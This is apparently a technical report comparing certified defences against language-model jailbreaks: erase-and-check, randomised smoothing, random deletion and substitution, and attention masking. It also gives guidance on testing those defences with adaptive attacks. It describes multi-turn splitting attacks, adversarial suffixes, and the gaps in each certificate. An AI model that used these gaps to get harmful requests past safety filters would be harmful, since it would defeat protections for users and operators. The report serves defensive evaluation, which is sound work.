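Requests split across several messages are worth testing even if the chat model refuses all attacks sent in one message. When Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four messages, with a different defence in place, DeepSeek gave harmful answers in 75.7% of conversations. Without a defence, it had refused all 100 single prompts.

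The adaptive search should count a prompt as successful only if it passes every check and still obtains a harmful answer. For a defence with a certificate, the search should focus mostly on longer additions, positions the certificate doesn't cover, and new wording. For variants without a certificate, it should also test short additions in every position. With RandEC, it should also try each prompt several times.

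The model that judges whether an answer is harmful should not also serve as the filter, because it could miss the same harmful content in both roles. Chao and colleagues do not allow defences submitted to their benchmark to use its judge. When an attack rarely succeeds, someone should read the answers counted as successes, because the judge's errors could account for all of them.

The report should give the success rate, the number of requests, and the effort behind each search. Even if no attack succeeds on 100 requests, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3% (calculated here), and that bound applies only to attackers who search no harder than the test did.

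## Comparing it with defences that vote over altered prompts

Several other certified defences run a classifier on many altered copies of a prompt, but they decide by vote instead of rejecting the prompt if any copy is flagged. They can cover edits that erase-and-check cannot, such as replaced words, but their guarantees usually cover fewer added tokens.

### How a vote produces a certificate

Most of these defences use randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. For text, altering a copy can mean deleting, masking or replacing tokens.

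The certificate relies on the random copies that leave out the attacked tokens. Suppose a filter labels 95% of the copies of a request harmful, and an attacker then replaces a few tokens. If 80% of the copies omit those tokens, those copies are unchanged and get the same labels as before. The attacker can change the labels of at most the other 20%, so at least 75% of the copies are still labelled harmful.

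In general, let q be the probability that a random copy contains none of the altered tokens. The attack can lower the winning label's share by at most 1 − q and raise the other label's share by at most the same amount. The result therefore stands if the winning label's margin is greater than 2(1 − q). In the example, the margin is 0.9 and 2(1 − q) is 0.4, so the result stands.

This reasoning works for either label, so a harmless prompt with a large enough margin is protected too. However, a defence can only estimate the shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and computing it may take from a thousand to a million filter calls.

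### What it costs to protect both labels

To compare the two rules, Kumar and colleagues took the texts that suffix erasing checks and rejected the prompt only if the filter flagged a majority of them. With an erase budget of d, there are d + 1 texts. Let s be the number of them that the filter flags when nobody has attacked the request. They proved that the vote can guarantee detection for at most min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋) added tokens, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The proof below fills in some steps.

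1. An attacker adds a tokens to the end of the request. The a texts with fewer than a tokens erased still contain part of the attack, and in the worst case the filter passes all of them.
2. The other d + 1 − a texts are the request itself and shortened versions of it. The filter flags at most s of these.
3. A majority needs more than (d + 1)/2 flags, so d + 1 − a must be greater than (d + 1)/2. Since a is a whole number, it can be at most ⌊d/2⌋.
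4. If a is s or more, the number of guaranteed flags is at most the smaller of a and d + 1 − a. That is never more than (d + 1)/2, so a can be at most s − 1.

With d = 20, the vote runs over 21 texts and needs 11 flags. If an attacker adds ten tokens, exactly 11 texts are free of the attack, but with eleven tokens only 10 are. The any-flag rule covers up to 20 added tokens with the same 21 filter calls.

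The vote also needs the filter to recognise incomplete requests. To cover ten added tokens, the filter has to flag the request with anything from zero to ten tokens missing from the end. "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" has nine words. If each word is one token, 12 of the 21 texts are empty, and a filter that passes empty texts can give at most nine flags. The vote would then accept this request even without an attack. Kumar and colleagues calculated the vote's best case for 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, and it was well below the erase-and-check certificate at useful suffix lengths.

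The number of flags required doesn't have to be one or a majority. If the defence rejects a prompt after t flags, the same counting gives at most d + 1 − t added tokens for harmful requests and t − 1 for harmless ones. The two limits always add up to d. (This extension and the table are worked out here.)

| Flags needed, d = 20 | Added tokens covered, harmful request | Added tokens covered, harmless prompt | Tokens that may be missing when the filter must still flag the request |
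|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-flag rule) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | up to 5 |
| 11 (majority) | 10 | 10 | up to 10 |

The any-flag rule spends the whole budget on harmful requests, which suits a defender who doesn't expect attacks on harmless ones.

### Relying on fragile suffixes

SmoothLLM protects the chat model's answer without filtering the prompt. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, sends every copy to the chat model and checks whether each answer is harmful. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. *SmoothLLM* reports that changing 10% of the characters in suffixes found by Zou and colleagues' attack could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

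Its guarantee assumes this fragility. The paper calls a suffix "k-unstable" if the attack fails when at least k of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Given k, the lengths of the request and suffix, and the number of copies, a formula gives the probability that the vote stops the attack. The guarantee doesn't cover a suffix that still works after k or more changes, however short it is, whereas the erase-and-check theorem doesn't depend on fragility.

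Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it doesn't strictly hold. Attack success rates fell steadily as more characters changed, but not to zero. Their fitted curves for Llama 2 level off at 1.3% for scattered changes and 4.3% for adjacent ones.

They therefore allow a small probability ε that an attack survives k or more changes. In their worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of suffix attacks on Llama 2, so it sets ε at 5%. The curve for scattered changes then gives k = 6. If a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, changing 24 characters at random alters at least six in the suffix about 98% of the time, so each altered copy has at least a 93% chance of defeating the attack. A vote over the ten copies they recommend would raise this to more than 99.99%, by this report's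 calculation.

That last step needs care because the definition sets a limit of ε for each suffix, while the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives one time in 20, in which case voting helps a great deal. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives almost any change, and extra copies don't help against that suffix. An attacker would look for suffixes of the second kind. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond the two seven-billion-parameter models they tested.

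### Deleting tokens at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) provides a certificate that doesn't need the fragility assumption. It repeatedly deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability p, classifies what remains each time, and takes a vote over the results. Although it only deletes elements, its certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions in any position.

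In each random copy of a text, every token is deleted independently with probability p. If an attacker inserts r tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability p^r, and those copies have the same distribution as random copies of the original text. So if the filter flags a share μ of the original's copies, it flags at least p^r × μ of the attacked text's copies. The majority vote still flags the attacked text if p^r × μ is at least one half.

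For short requests, the condition is severe. The table shows how much of a 16-token request would remain, even if the filter labelled every copy correctly. (The figures are calculated here.)

| Added tokens to cover | Share of tokens to delete | Average tokens left of the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 |
| 3 | 79% | 3.3 |
| 6 | 89% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.5 |

To cover 20 added tokens, the defence would have to delete the entire request in about 57% of the copies. No filter could classify those copies correctly unless it treated empty text as harmful.

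Huang and colleagues designed the method for detecting malicious software, where files are long enough to classify even with nearly all their bytes deleted. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, their detector was 96.5% accurate, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary one, and its predictions were certified against a median of 137 edited bytes. That is about 0.06% of a file, but many malware detection rules depend on fewer than 128 bytes. The procedure needed about 1,000 classifier calls per file.

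They also let the defender favour one label by changing the share of votes it needs. For malicious files, this raised the median certificate to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By their formula, a certificate that large requires the detector to reject a file when as few as about 5% of its copies look malicious (calculated here). This threshold is closer to the any-flag rule, and it lengthens the guarantee for the same reason.

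*CERT-ED* (2024) applies random deletion to text tokens and to classifiers with more than two labels. *AdaptDel* makes the deletion rate depend on the text's length, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and remain recognisable. It reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this corresponds to only about four more edits (estimated here), because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by about ten million.

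Random deletion has a clear advantage over subset erasing because the number of calls doesn't grow rapidly with the prompt's length. Even for a 1,000-token prompt, a sample of 1,000 copies may be enough. But the filter has to recognise the harm from the scattered tokens that remain. This is plausible if the whole text is harmful, as with a long piece of propaganda, but much less plausible if only one sentence is.

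### Replacing tokens, with a very low threshold

Chen and colleagues certify filters against token substitutions. Their main method replaces some tokens in each copy of the prompt with random ones. On 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the filter, they certified an average of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in the request.

A guarantee covering many more than two substitutions would be undesirable. Replacing "bomb" with "cake" in a request for instructions makes it harmless, and a guarantee that covered this change would force the filter to reject the harmless version too. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that someone could change an average of 2.12 tokens in each request before its harmful meaning might disappear, so their certificate is already close to the sensible limit for these requests.

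Their other main figure, 6.41, is for Llama-3-8B in a test meant to resemble a suffix attack. They added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of each request and randomly altered everything after the first ten tokens. The certificate covers an average of 6.41 substitutions in the altered region. It doesn't mean the filter withstands any suffix of six tokens, and Chen and colleagues decline to compare it with certificates for appended text.

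Both figures depend on an extremely low threshold. The defence rejects a prompt if the filter's average score over the random copies reaches 0.000046, which for yes-or-no verdicts means 46 flags in a million copies. This is close to rejecting a prompt whenever any copy is flagged. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10% or 50% in six representative tests of substitutions anywhere in the prompt, the average certificate fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using ordinary chatbot prompts, but caution that this doesn't independently establish how often the defence would reject harmless prompts.

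A threshold this low also takes many calls to apply. At that threshold, the filter would flag one copy in about 22,000 (calculated here), so a small sample would usually contain no flags. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request. They estimate that using 10,000 would have lowered the average certificate across the six tests from about 1.6 substitutions to 1.4.

Their attack experiments show why a voting defence needs a proof as well as a test score. A strong attack with 20-token suffixes reduced the refusal rate of almost every non-random defence to nearly zero, but three defences based on random changes still refused 62% to 88% of the attacked prompts. Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of real strength. Random changes make it hard for a search program to tell whether it is making progress, so the attack may simply have missed suffixes that work. (They did not test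 erase-and-check.)

### A radius condition that is too weak

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* reports much larger certificates for an attention-masking method. The method keeps a random selection of the user's tokens, prevents the model from attending to the others, and takes a majority vote. It also involves training the model to work with such incomplete prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the paper reports that the success rate of Zou and colleagues' suffix attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when the defence kept 70% of the tokens.

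The certificate is less convincing than the test result. The paper's theorem and algorithm require the voting margin to exceed 1 − 2q, where q is again the probability that a copy contains none of the altered tokens. The standard argument requires 2(1 − q), which is larger by one. The paper also derives 2(1 − q) in its proof, but then presents the 1 − 2q condition as following from it.

A small example shows that the printed condition can certify a result that an attacker can reverse. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and each copy keeps five. A copy then leaves out any particular token half the time, so q = 0.5, and the printed condition requires only a margin above zero. If the filter flags 60% of the copies, the margin is 0.2 and the prompt gets a certificate. But an attacker who replaces one token can affect half of all copies. If the filter now passes all of those, the share it flags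 can fall to 10%, and the vote changes from harmful to harmless. (The example is worked out here.)

The correction has a large effect. The published radii below are medians, and the last column assumes that every copy gets the same label, which is the best possible case. (That column is calculated here.)

| Share of tokens kept | Published radius | Highest radius under the correct condition |
|---|---|---|
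| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

At the recommended setting of 70%, a majority vote can't certify a result against even one changed token, because the change affects 70% of the copies, which is enough to reverse the result.

The formal set of attacks is also narrower than the one the paper describes. According to the text, the attacker may substitute, insert or delete tokens, but the formal definition counts the positions where two prompts differ, which only works for prompts of equal length. An inserted token would shift all later tokens by one place, and the proof doesn't account for this. Even a corrected certificate would cover only substitutions, so it wouldn't cover the suffix attack in the paper's main test.

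None of this disproves the fall from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this drop is an experimental result and should be read with Chen and colleagues' warning about attacks on random defences in mind.

### Reducing the number of calls

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) try to avoid the thousands of calls that a smoothing certificate usually needs for each input. Their method, ProxC, does most of the computation in advance.

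1. Collect a few hundred typical inputs, which don't need labels, and run the expensive certificate on each.
2. Run the classifier on one randomly altered copy of each input and record its confidence.
3. Choose a confidence threshold that inputs without a certificate rarely pass, allowing for the effect of an attack.
4. For each new input, alter one copy at random and approve the prediction if the classifier's confidence is above the threshold.

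The approval takes a single call. Working out the label by vote takes another 50 in their main version, for a total of 51.

They tested it on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, using the method from *CERT-ED* as the slower certificate. For one inserted token, the share of stories with a correct and certified label fell from 84.7% to 66.3%. For five insertions, it fell from 14.5% to 4.5%. A system can recover the lost certificates by running the full procedure whenever the quick check fails, but this saves much less time.

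The guarantee also differs in that it holds only on average over all future inputs. It limits how often an attack both changes the label and passes the quick check, and Zargarbashi and colleagues set this limit at 5%. Such an average could be worthless for a safety filter. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, every harmful request could get past the filter and the rate would still be only 0.1%. A builder could collect only harmful requests in step 1, so that the average applies to them alone. But the guarantee still assumes that future requests resemble the collected ones, and attackers can choose requests that don't.

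### Choosing between the certificates

The certified sizes in these papers are not comparable, and even a single method gives different sizes for different kinds of edit. Suppose random deletion removes 90% of the tokens and the filter flags 90% of the copies. With a simple majority, Huang and colleagues' formulas then cover 15 deletions, five insertions or four substitutions by the attacker (calculated here). The formulas count edits from the attacked text back to the original, so the row for deletions covers an attacker's insertions.

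A certificate for two substitutions and one for 20 added tokens can't be compared by those numbers, because they cover different attacks. Erase-and-check gives no guarantee if an attacker replaces a single word, and a certificate for substitutions doesn't cover even one appended token. Certificates may also count characters or bytes instead of tokens.

| Defence | Edits covered | Label protected | Main assumption | Calls per prompt | Certified size |
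|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix erasing, any-flag rule | Tokens added at the end | Harmful | The filter flags the plain request | 21 | 20 added tokens |
| Suffix erasing, majority vote | Tokens added at the end | Either | The filter is also right about shortened texts | 21 | At most 10 added tokens |
| Subset erasing, any-flag rule | Tokens added anywhere | Harmful | The filter flags the plain request | 7,176 for 35 tokens | 3 added tokens |
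| SmoothLLM | Fragile suffixes | Harmless answer | Suffixes usually fail when altered | About 10, to the chat model | A probability, not a size |
| Random deletion | Insertions, deletions and substitutions | Either | The filter works on the remnants | About 1,000 | Median of 137 bytes, for malware |
| Random replacement | Substitutions | Harmful | A very low threshold is acceptable | 1,000,000 | Average of 2.02 tokens, or 6.41 in the padded region |
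| Attention masking | Substitutions | Either | The model works on incomplete prompts | 100,000 | None when it keeps half the tokens or more |
| ProxC | Insertions, in the text test | Either | Future inputs resemble past ones | 51 | 1 added token for 66% of news stories |

For a short request with tokens added at the end or in one block, erase-and-check guarantees protection against the longest additions with the fewest calls. Random deletion is worth trying when prompts are long, the harmful content is spread throughout and the attacker may edit the text anywhere. Chen and colleagues' approach suits cases where the main concern is replaced words, but it needs a million calls per prompt, which is too many for most live systems. A builder could still use it offline to compare how well candidate filters withstand small changes in wording.
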